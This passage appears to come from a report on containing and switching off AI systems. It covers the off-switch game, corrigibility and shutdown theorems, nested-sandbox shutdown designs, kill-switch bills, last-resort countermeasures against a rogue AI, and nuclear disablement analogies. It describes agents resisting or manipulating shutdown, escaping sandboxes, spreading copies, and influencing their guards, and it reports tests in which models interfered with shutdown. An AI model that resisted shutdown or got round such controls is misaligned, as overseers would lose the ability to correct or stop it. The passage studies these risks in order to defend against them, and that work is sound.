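A sequel, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), deals with agents that pursue goals over many steps. It proves that anyone can extract a model of the environment from such an agent by giving it suitable goals and watching what it does. For example, suppose we want to know how likely a machine is to jam. We tell the agent to use the machine 100 times, and to begin by pressing one button if it is aiming for at most 30 jams and another if it is aiming for more. If it presses the first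 button, 30 or fewer jams is probably the easier goal. We repeat this with other numbers until its choice changes, which gives us an estimate of how often the machine jams.

If P is the true probability of some outcome and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the number of stages in the longest goals the agent can handle and δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible success rate. For an agent that handles goals of 201 stages at least 80% as well as possible, the estimate of an even chance would be off by at most about 0.056. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not contain such a model. The original proof assumed that the agent never acts at random and can see the whole state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial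 Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions, although choosing at random makes the extracted model less accurate.

A system needs a model of the world to act competently over many steps, but it doesn't have to learn that model through its own actions. In the experiment by Richens and colleagues, the agents learned from recordings of random behaviour in a small artificial world, and longer recordings enabled them to achieve goals that took more steps. Random behaviour is useful data because it includes the bad moves that an expert would avoid.

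Richens and colleagues also note that an accurate model can be used to plan for any well-defined goal without further interaction. This is encouraging for people who want a useful oracle, but it also means that a good enough oracle already contains most of what an agent would need. In environments that nobody can model well in advance, they expect an agent will have to learn some things by acting, at whatever speed the environment responds.

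### Practice with a checker

Trial and error has mattered much more in the training of language models since 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a clear demonstration. The company took a model that had learned from text and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. It rewarded correct answers and gave the model no examples of good reasoning to imitate. During this training, the model, called R1-Zero, improved its single-attempt success rate on problems from a difficult American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

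The same paper also reports a result in favour of passive learning. A smaller model trained to imitate the larger one's solutions solved 72.6% of the competition problems, while the same small model trained by trial and error solved only 47.0%. Like the student who sees two well-chosen tests, the imitating model learned from an experienced teacher, but that teacher, the larger model, had first learned by trial and error.

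Researchers disagree about how much of this ability is new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) let models attempt each problem many times. The models trained by trial and error did better on the first attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. This suggests that practice had mostly made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce occasionally. Researchers at NVIDIA then reported in *ProRL* (2025) that a model trained for much longer solved some problems that the original model never solved. Both groups used models far less capable than the leading systems of 2026, so their results may not show how much practice adds to those systems.

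The best-known argument for going further is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) by David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. They argue that AI is running out of human data good enough to improve the strongest models, and that imitation cannot take a system far beyond what people already know. For example, a system trained on an earlier century's writings would have inherited that century's mistakes about physics. To correct them, it would have had to make predictions, test them and learn from the results.

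Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mostly from long streams of their own experience. Rewards would come from measurements of the world instead of a person's opinion of an answer. For example, an agent that helps someone get fit might learn from that person's heart rate and sleep.

Silver and Sutton's evidence is strongest in games and mathematics. AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves. As Gwern describes, it then played against itself, explored positions that no human game had contained, and became better than any person. They also cite AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. In both cases, a computer could check each attempt quickly and almost without error.

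There is no such judge for health, because a person's fitness takes months to change and depends on much besides the agent's advice. Silver and Sutton accept that experience of the physical world takes time to collect, and suggest that this may naturally slow AI's progress, which is close to Kelly's view. They also acknowledge that people would have fewer opportunities to intervene if agents acted on their own for long periods.

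### Where the system acts

How much a builder gives up by restricting an AI depends on where the AI practises. AlphaGo and AlphaProof practised inside a computer. An AI that can't act on the outside world could do the same if its builders included the game or the proof checker in its contained environment, so the need for this kind of practice is not an argument against containment.

Simulators are much less useful for discovering facts about the outside world. Before a programmer can simulate the mouse colony, she has to decide whether the bacterium causes inflammation or the other way round. An AI that experiments on the simulated mice will find the answer she built in. Simulations can reveal unexpected consequences of known laws, as when engineers simulate a new wing, but they can't reveal a law that was left out of the simulation. Mathematics and programming avoid this problem because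 running a program shows what it does.

In a laboratory, an AI can discover facts that nobody has put into the computer. The builders can still limit it to a short list of actions, such as choosing the next concentration to test, and instruments can return the results without any conversation. Choosing the next test is most valuable here because materials are expensive, but it does not always save time. The chemist's ten tests must be run one after another because each depends on the last. If a test takes a day, she needs ten days, whereas a laboratory with enough equipment could test about 1,000 evenly spaced concentrations at once and have the answer in one day.

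An oracle can also experiment through people. It suggests a test, a technician carries it out, and the result becomes part of the data for a later answer or training run. The oracle gets the same information as if it had worked the equipment itself, though more slowly, and the technician can refuse. But the oracle then influences the data it will learn from. If its training rewards long-run accuracy, it could gain by suggesting experiments with predictable results, much as it could by steering its users from questions about earthquakes to questions about tides, which are easier to predict.

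A system can learn some facts only from its own contact with the world or from records of similar systems. Nobody can look up how customers or a rival's AI will respond to a new kind of AI, for example, because it has not happened yet. Practice in the open world is also the hardest kind to contain, because mistakes, such as a mistaken email to a customer, affect real people.

### Acting in training and acting in use

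An AI may act while it is learning and then lose the ability. AlphaGo learned by playing, but its owners could then have limited it to recommending moves to a human player. A language model that has practised on millions of mathematics problems can answer questions in a text window, with no tools. Even if the most capable systems must learn by trial and error, their builders could restrict them after training.

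A system can also learn without acting and then act later, as did the network that learned only from recordings and then ran its own experiments. Similarly, plugins in 2023 gave ChatGPT ways to act, although its model had learned mostly from text. Builders therefore cannot assume that a system is unable to act well just because it never acted in training.

Taking away a system's tools after training limits what it can do, whereas not rewarding it for results during training is meant to limit the goals it acquires. This is why Bengio's team trains its Predictor on a fixed dataset. A builder who trains a model by trial and error and then only lets it answer questions may get a very capable oracle, but has to worry, as Armstrong and O'Rourke did, that it has acquired goals and might try to escape. Training the model inside a sealed computer protects people outside during training, but the model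 may still learn to pursue rewards.

Preventing an AI from acting while it is in use also has a drawback that more training cannot remove, because each new case contains facts that were not in any dataset. Suppose a program crashes and either of two lines could be responsible. An AI that can only read the program may have to guess, but one that can run it will change one line, try again and know the answer in a few seconds. This is an intervention, just like giving the bacterium to a mouse. An oracle's user can run the same test by hand and report back, but a difficult fault may take 50 attempts, and most programmers would rather let the AI run the program and stop it if something goes wrong.

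## Can a running AI be switched off?

Most users of AI agents already let them act and rely on being able to stop them if something goes wrong. This works only if the AI doesn't try to prevent people from stopping it and somebody can reach every machine it runs on. Most of the theoretical work is about the first condition, because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on in order to achieve it.

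### A robot that waits for an answer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an AI would gain by letting a person switch it off, using a game between one human and one robot. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it isn't sure whether the action it is considering would be good for her. It can act at once, for example by disabling its off switch so that she can't interfere. It can also switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to allow it or press the switch.

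Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Its choices have these expected values:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2;
- switching itself off: 0;
- waiting for a human who always decides correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by waiting, because the human will press the switch only when the action would have hurt her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot of this kind never loses by waiting for a human who always decides correctly, and that it gains whenever it is uncertain whether the action would help or hurt her.

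Real people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Waiting for the human's decision is worth more than acting without her, which is worth 2, only if her error rate e is below 0.4. If she is wrong a quarter of the time, waiting is worth 3.5, so the robot leaves its off switch alone. If she is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 1, and the robot does better by acting without her.

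Designers sometimes want an AI that its user can't switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. But a car that can disregard a toddler because toddlers make bad decisions could also disregard an adult if it judged the adult's decisions to be bad enough.

### What the robot has to be unsure about

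The limit of 0.4 in the example equals the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 9 and waiting would be worth 9.5 − 10e, so it would wait only for a human who errs less than 5% of the time. A completely certain robot would not wait for anyone who ever made a mistake. The robot's choice depends on how confident it is, whether or not that confidence is justified.

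Designers might respond by making the robot less certain about what its owner wants, but a robot with no information about those wishes can't tell which plan is worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot became less useful once it was more uncertain than the evidence warranted, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. That is discouraging for applying the idea to a general assistant, which has a very wide range of possible actions.

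The tolerable error rate can be very small even if the robot has some doubt. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant that is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. Asking adds so little because the assistant is already 90% sure that she would like the hotel, and a bad booking would leave her at most 10 worse off. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant should book without asking.

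People's answers are often misleading. The assistant may mishear its user, or she may say she wants the hotel because she would like to be the sort of person who does. Neth worries that an AI could distrust people's answers in the same way when considering a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it started with strange beliefs about what people like, it could be confident enough to go ahead. The game was supposed to spare designers from describing human preferences correctly, but they would still have to give the AI sensible beliefs about those preferences.

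In the game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. A language model does have another source, the enormous amount of human writing it learned from.

The robot in the game values the human's decision because it wants what is good for her. A misaligned AI is a harder case still, because it has learned some other goal in training and may understand that she objects but have no reason to care.

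### The shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) began with an agent whose makers have given it a flawed goal. They called a system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it or turn it off, and studied the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, and should not try to prevent or provoke a press. It should make sure any agents it builds obey the button too. The rest of the time, it should do its job well.

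An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when somebody presses the button, but this can give it a reason to block the button or to cause a press. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent expects 10 points from its work if it keeps running, and that there is an even chance of a press. If shutting down earns 2 points, leaving the button alone is worth 6 on average, while blocking it is worth 9 after subtracting one point for the effort. If shutting down earns 20 points, leaving the button alone is worth 15 on average, and the agent can get 20 by making sure that somebody presses it. Soares and colleagues point out that it might do so by deliberately causing harm, since people would press the button to stop the harm.

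With a reward of exactly 10, the agent would gain nothing by influencing the button. But the value of its work changes whenever a new opportunity appears, so the reward would have to change too. Stuart Armstrong devised a correction that keeps the reward equal to the value of the work, which makes the agent indifferent to the button. This removes any reason to block the button but gives the agent no reason to repair it if it breaks.

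Soares and colleagues rejected simply adding penalties for deception and tampering. The agent would still have an incentive to influence its programmers, so it would look for methods that the definition of tampering didn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. None of the designs they examined met all their requirements.

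Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved that the difficulty goes beyond agents that maximise a score. He considers an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, where its choice affects only the probability of a press. His first theorem is that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome in which it keeps running, and will reliably try to cause the press if it prefers the outcome in which it shuts down.

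The theorem has six conditions, and any competent agent would seem to meet most of them. For example, the agent thinks at least one step ahead and prefers a higher chance of getting what it wants to a lower one. A more debatable condition is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only because of the effects.

This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about shutting down, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have one. Imagine a research agent that can discover zero to five facts in either a short run or a long run. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. Suppose it has no preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with four. Since it prefers a long run with five facts to a long run with four, it must also prefer the long run with five to the short run with three. By the same reasoning,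 each short run can tie with at most one long run. At most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run are therefore ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30, and in those cases it has a reason to influence the button.

The third theorem is about patience, the willingness to accept less now to get more later. An agent with any patience will sometimes accept a loss now to influence the button later, and a more patient agent will accept a larger loss. Designers can't avoid this by building impatient agents, because an agent that never sacrifices anything for a later benefit can't carry out a plan. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on stopping AI agents, describes this as a trade-off in which the qualities that make an agent useful can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

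Developers could train an agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident that the dislike was strong enough and covered every kind of tampering. He is more interested in agents that don't compare every pair of outcomes. Such an agent would prefer five facts to four in runs of the same length, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained small agents of this kind to collect coins on a grid. An agent could make its game longer by moving onto a particular square. The trained agents chose between long and short games almost at random, and collected nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. Thorstad objects that an agent like this gives up a great deal. If a longer game offered a thousand times as many coins, it would still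 choose the short one about half the time. This loss matters less if the owner decides how long the agent runs, since the agent works well for any length of time, but more if the agent has to keep itself running, as a robot does when it recharges its battery.

### The dog and the order to drop it

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a catastrophe from Thornley's theorems, because in Thornley's setting nobody has yet asked the agent for anything. A request can change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep working until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. An urgent request is also evidence that something has gone badly wrong. To conclude that an AI would ignore an emphatic warning that it was about to cause a disaster, we would have to assume that it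 cared very little about what people want. Thorstad considers this a large step from the claim that it won't always obey.

This is a reasonable objection to people who treat the theorems as evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. It is less reassuring for people who want to rely on the off switch, because they would need the switch most if the AI did care very little about what people want. Thorstad can also predict his dog's behaviour from long experience of dogs, but nobody has comparable experience of an AI more capable than its owners. In tests, some current models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though Thorstad thinks these results are too limited to support predictions about a catastrophe.

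### Making shutdown the AI's goal

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests making the AI's main goal to get itself switched off, whereas the other designs try to make it accept shutdown. Its second goal would be to do the work people give it, which it would pursue if it couldn't get itself switched off.

The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Its builders would make the outer one as strong as they could and the inner one deliberately weak, with a shutdown button just outside the inner one. They would try to ensure that any dangerous ability would also let the AI escape the inner sandbox. For example, they could set up a web page that shuts the AI down when anyone visits it. The AI could then switch itself off immediately if it gained free access to the internet or persuaded someone to visit the page.

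An AI may try to avoid detection by security systems that watch for dangerous behaviour. In Conitzer's design, the AI would want to set off the alarm, so it would have no reason to hide what it could do.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) had already addressed the objection that an AI of this type would manipulate people into shutting it down, arguing that the problem was not so serious. Conitzer's button makes it even less serious, as long as the AI becomes able to reach the button before it becomes able to threaten anyone.

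Conitzer calls the basic argument "anything but watertight". An AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world, or build other powerful AIs beforehand to make sure it stayed off. It might also spend so much time looking for a way to shut itself down that it did little work. Training could produce an AI that appears to have the intended goal but pursues another one in situations its makers haven't checked.

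Conitzer also sketches a proof that the method would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous AI, mainly to show how much the proof has to assume. It assumes that the builders anticipate every dangerous ability, that abilities grow gradually enough for a weaker AI to give a warning, that this AI presses the button immediately, and that people then stop building stronger systems. Conitzer worries that people would instead strengthen the inner sandbox until the AI went back to work, and do so again each time it got out. If it didn't get out for years, people might come to depend on it completely, and it might then find the button.

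### One data centre or a thousand computers

To switch off an AI, even one that never resists, its operators must be able to reach the computers it runs on. Stopping an AI that runs in a single data centre is easy. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, published by Scientific American in September 2026, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND calls a local cutoff switch "probably technically trivial", since an operator can unplug a cable. Cutting the network connection may also be enough.

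The US government has already used the law to do something similar. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order worked because one company controlled the models and complied.

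Stopping a program that has spread is much harder. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, gives the example of an AI used to spread a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. Defenders would have to stop all the copies at the same time, device by device. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and the defenders have a 99% chance of finding and stopping each one. They will miss ten on average, and their chance of stopping all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. If a surviving copy can spread again, they have to start over.

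A leading AI model is harder to spread than an ordinary computer worm because it needs powerful hardware to run at a useful speed. Defenders could concentrate on the places that have such hardware. They would still have to find out which machines were running the model, and a copy on a rented server may look like any other customer's program.

Turning off a model that runs in one place stops the agent from making new decisions, but it doesn't stop programs the agent has started on other computers or payments it has scheduled. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, wrote on LinkedIn that an emergency shutdown is possible for a centralised system under its operator's full control. Many agents now have permission to act on other software and machines, which he thinks makes a shutdown much more difficult.

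Operators may also be able to stop a system but find that too many people depend on it. Papernot expects this obstacle to grow as hospitals, companies and public administrations build AI into their work. Cutting off computing power would stop their legitimate uses along with the dangerous one, and he thinks the costs would be "enormous".

The disruption a shutdown would cause depends partly on how narrowly operators can target it. If one customer's agent is attacking websites, the provider can close that customer's account and leave a hospital's service running. If the model itself is faulty, the provider may have to withdraw it from everyone. A hospital that had kept an older model or a paper procedure in reserve could manage for a while, but it has to pay for that backup even in years when nothing goes wrong.

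### RAND's last resorts

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined ways to counter an AI that had already spread around the world and threatened an imminent catastrophe. He considered measures that could in principle be carried out quickly and without international agreement: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI deployed against the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), he concluded that none of them is a reliable solution and that they could themselves cause catastrophic damage.

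An electromagnetic pulse is a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI* mentions that the United States produced a powerful one in 1962 by detonating a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific. A pulse could damage the computers that run power stations and intensive care units as well as those running the AI. A government would need many such explosions to cover the world, most of them over other countries.

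A government could try to shut down the internet by interfering with the protocols that pass traffic between networks. But the internet has so many cables and routes that it may be practically impossible to disconnect completely. Disconnection would also leave existing copies of the AI running on their own machines. It would slow their spread, but also make it harder for the people hunting them to coordinate.

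Specialised AI could search for the copies much faster than people could and, if it worked, would do less damage than a pulse. Vermeer calls it "tool AI", although a program that tracks down and disrupts another program is an agent in the usual sense. It would need access to an enormous number of other people's computers, so its owners would want a reliable way to switch it off too.

These options are all poor, but they are meant for an extreme case. Vermeer told Hall that local measures could be enough for the kinds of incidents seen so far. His findings are mainly a reason to stop an AI before it spreads.

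### Chips that need permission to run

Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall about a different kind of switch. Each data-centre chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Trains have long had a similar device, a handle that applies the brakes if the driver lets go.

This would solve much of the problem of finding the copies. Whoever controlled the signal could stop sending it, and every copy on such a chip would stop within a minute, including copies nobody knew about. The AI would also stop if the operators were absent or locked out, whereas with an ordinary switch it would keep running.

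The switch would not work on chips already in use unless somebody could modify them, so for years it would not cover every chip. A copy of the AI that could run on ordinary computers would escape it. The message would also have to be impossible to forge, so the switch would be only as secure as its cryptography.

A switch this powerful would be dangerous. An attacker who blocked the signal could stop every hospital and company that depended on the chips, and a government that controlled it could cut off its critics or a foreign competitor. Separate signals for each data centre would limit the damage, but then the authorities would again need to know where the AI was running. Nitzberg presents the switch as something that could be built, but says that a kill switch for AI is still more of an aspiration than a reality.

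### The 2026 proposals for a mandatory switch

The most detailed American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve records for investigators. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

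The sponsors cite an OpenAI model's recent hack of Hugging Face and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June, when the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" because it had no more suitable power. Lieu argues that the government needs an option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". His bill would have officials restrict a system first and shut it down only if nothing less would work.

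TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists some of the incidents that would allow the department to act, including a loss of control over a system and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The department could use the second provision only after the harm had occurred. It could use the loss-of-control provision earlier, if somebody recognised the loss of control and reported it.

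According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a powerful model and allows fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order. A company at the threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times as much. For a company that earned $50 billion a year, it would be about 15% of a day's revenue. Such a company could afford to disobey for weeks, though its executives might have other reasons to comply.

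A revenue threshold exempts small developers, but it also exempts a model that earns nothing because its makers give it away. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't turn off their copies, whatever the law requires. The bill is therefore best suited to models that a large company runs on its own servers, which are also the easiest to stop.

The debate intensified in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress on frontier AI and the heads of rival companies supported him. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then told the BBC that kill switches might need to be mandatory. A company may accept a switch more readily if its competitors must have one too. The House bill was still in committee at that point.

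Hale (2026) reported on 14 September, in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, that the UK government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The headline quotes the objection that superintelligences created in the United States would still steamroll a country with a kill switch. A British switch would do little about an AI running in Virginia, but it could stop one running in a British data centre, whoever had built it, which would be useful in a local emergency.

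Supporters of the American bill say a switch would help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares it to the brakes that allow people to drive fast. The comparison works if companies use the switch as readily as drivers brake. They may be more reluctant, because a needless shutdown could do more harm than the few seconds a driver loses by braking needlessly.

### Who would press it, and when

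Nitzberg thinks the main difficulty lies with the people involved, who might have to decide before they have all the information. RAND has rehearsed this decision in an exercise that it ran four times, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025). Participants played senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for the country and then recommend a response to the president. In a real attack, the agents would continue to act while the officials met.

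Vermeer thinks companies have incentives not to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown disrupts their operations and hurts their competitive position. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's AI starts behaving strangely and there is a 5% chance of a disaster costing $10 billion. Switching the system off for a few days would cost the company $100 million. The expected damage is $500 million, so a shutdown is the better choice overall. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $50 million, and it saves money by leaving the system on.

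Giving the decision to a government official removes the concern about revenue but creates other problems. If alarms like this one are real 5% of the time, an official who acts on all of them will be wrong in 19 cases out of 20. Each time, hospitals and companies will lose a service they need, and nobody will be able to prove that the shutdown prevented anything. An official who waits for better evidence will look sensible in those 19 cases.

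Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School therefore thinks that companies must decide in advance how they will respond. Without the right policies, he told Hall, "they have no prayer in a kill switch system". He describes a kill switch as a set of measures that can stop a system, isolate it, or safely reduce what it does. A small, reversible step is easier to take on weak evidence than a complete shutdown, so a company could decide, for instance, that an agent found outside its permitted network loses its access immediately and that managers will discuss the reasons afterwards.

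Some of these steps could be automatic, so that they wouldn't depend on someone having the nerve to take them. The designers would then have to choose how sensitive to make the triggers. A sensitive trigger would interrupt useful work so often that managers would be tempted to turn it off, while a less sensitive one might miss early signs of trouble. Kahana and Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, both recommend better monitoring, which would reduce both false alarms and missed warnings, and would also have helped the owner of Wiener's bottle factory.

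## Does the comparison with disabling nuclear weapons hold?

Nobody has much experience of switching off a dangerous AI, but governments have spent about 80 years keeping nuclear weapons from going off. Nuclear weapons are the most destructive machines anyone has built, yet armed forces store thousands of them, lock them with codes and sometimes take them apart, and none has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident. If people can do this with a machine designed to destroy a city, it seems odd to think they couldn't do it with a computer.

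### Locks and missing parts

The simplest way to disable a weapon is to keep part of it somewhere else. A state can store its warheads apart from its missiles, so that a thief or a rebellious officer would need both. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) also describes removing critical components and storing them separately until an order authorises their use.

Armed forces can also lock a complete weapon with a permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching it without the right code. The 1996 manual describes such locks as a way to delay an unauthorised explosion, and the delay gives guards time to recover the weapon. On some American weapons, a person can also disable essential parts by command without causing an explosion. Others have a system that destroys critical parts automatically if it detects tampering. Not every weapon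 has every feature, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*.

Other devices guard against accidents. A "stronglink" blocks electricity from the firing circuit until it receives a particular pattern of pulses, which lightning is extremely unlikely to produce. A person has to supply one such pattern, because the weapon doesn't store it. A "weaklink" is a part the weapon needs in order to explode. It fails early in a fire, so the weapon can no longer explode by the time the stronglink fails. The department requires the chance of a premature nuclear explosion to be at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and at most one in a million in an accident.

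Under what insiders call the "always/never rule", a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and never otherwise. These aims conflict because every added lock could fail when the president wants the weapon to work. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) therefore requires protection against "denial of authorized use" as well as unauthorised use. The owner of an AI faces the same conflict, since a switch that makes a hospital's system easy to stop in an emergency also makes it easier to sabotage. The closest AI equivalent of a permissive action link would be a chip that runs only while it receives a permission signal.

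### South Africa's six bombs

Dismantling a weapon is harder to reverse than locking it. South Africa had six finished bombs and parts of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction on 26 February 1990. Each contained 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and would have exploded with the force of 10,000 to 18,000 tonnes of TNT, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*.

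Waldo Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee in charge, said that workers began dismantling the first bomb in July 1990 and had essentially finished with all of them by the end of June 1991. They melted down the uranium, and the last of it reached the country's civilian Atomic Energy Corporation on the night of 5 September.

They did all this in secret. South Africa agreed to international inspection only afterwards, and it didn't mention the weapons in its first inventory of nuclear material. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported discrepancies in the uranium accounts but no sign of a weapons programme, according to the Belfer Center. De Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993, a day after officials had finished destroying its documents.

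The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how inspectors then checked the work. One test of whether a component had been destroyed was whether restoring it would be faster or cheaper than making a new one. The inspectors applied a similar test to two shafts in the Kalahari Desert that South Africa had dug for nuclear tests, which workers filled with sand and concrete plugs. A company that withdraws an AI model but keeps its weights would fail this test, because reloading a file is much faster than training a new model.

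The hardest part was proving that no uranium was missing. The enrichment plant's waste filled more than 270 cylinders, which together contained far more uranium-235, the explosive isotope, than the bombs did. Nobody had measured the waste precisely, so a small error in the estimate could have hidden enough uranium for a bomb. The IAEA spent 21 months comparing the plant's operating records with its declared output before it was satisfied.

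South Africa's case supports the people who want to disable AI in one important respect. Workers made the bombs harmless by taking out the uranium, without having to redesign them. People might likewise protect themselves from an AI they don't know how to align by refusing to run it.

But South Africa's government no longer wanted its bombs. Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet threat was receding, so the weapons had become a liability. Stumpf concluded that permanent disarmament depends on a fundamental political decision, and that technical or military decisions probably won't achieve it.

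### Yongbyon's equipment in storage

North Korea shows what can happen when the owner of a disabled machine may still want it. In 2007 it agreed with the United States and four other countries to disable its plutonium factories at Yongbyon, in return for fuel and the lifting of some sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *NK Shuts Down Reactor; Talks Progress* explains that this meant altering the factories so that restarting them would take extra time and effort. The agreement left North Korea with its existing bombs and plutonium.

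The American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker inspected the site in February 2008. Hecker (2008) reports in *Report of Visit to the Democratic People's Republic of North Korea (DPRK)* that the North Koreans had completed 10 of the 12 steps on their own list. They had removed furnaces and lathes, cut pipes and stripped out the inside of the cooling tower. They had also deliberately slowed the unloading of the reactor's 8,000 fuel rods because they thought the other countries were behind on their promises.

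The workers had stored all the equipment they removed. Hecker believed that North Korea's leaders had decided to stop making plutonium if the other countries kept their side of the agreement, but wanted to be able to restart if it failed. He estimated that a restart would take 6 to 12 months at that stage, or 12 to 18 months if North Korea finished the remaining work and gave up its unused fuel.

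North Korea blew up the cooling tower in June 2008, as PBS (2008) reported. The countries then failed to agree on how to verify North Korea's declarations, and in April 2009 North Korea expelled the monitors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, it later announced that it had extracted the plutonium from all 8,000 rods by the end of August, less than five months after the expulsion. The plutonium was probably enough for one more warhead. In April 2013 North Korea said it would also restart the reactor, and by March 2026 the reactor appeared to be on its seventh load of fuel, according to VOA's Korean service (2026).

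The disablement still helped delay North Korea's plutonium production. The reactor could make about six kilograms a year, roughly enough for one bomb, and it was off for nearly six years. Some of that delay was North Korea's choice, since Hecker's estimates imply that it could have restarted the reactor much sooner.

North Korea had another way to make bombs. In November 2010 it showed Hecker a plant for enriching uranium, with about 2,000 centrifuges arranged in six groups called cascades. The 2007 agreement didn't cover enrichment, and North Korean officials had told him in 2008 that no such programme existed. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026) reports that the agency has since identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 cascades.

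An AI company could be in North Korea's position if it agreed to disable a model but kept the means to restore it. Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June 2026 and brought them back 19 days later. The government had allowed their return, so this broke no agreement, but Anthropic had nothing to rebuild, whereas North Korea had to reinstall the furnaces at Yongbyon.

### Guarding something that can choose its words

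A nuclear bomb's locks have to withstand thieves, fires and lightning, but the bomb has no goals and no knowledge of its guards, so it won't try to defeat the locks itself. A misaligned AI might want to get past its restrictions, and if the people guarding it read what it writes, it can try to influence them.

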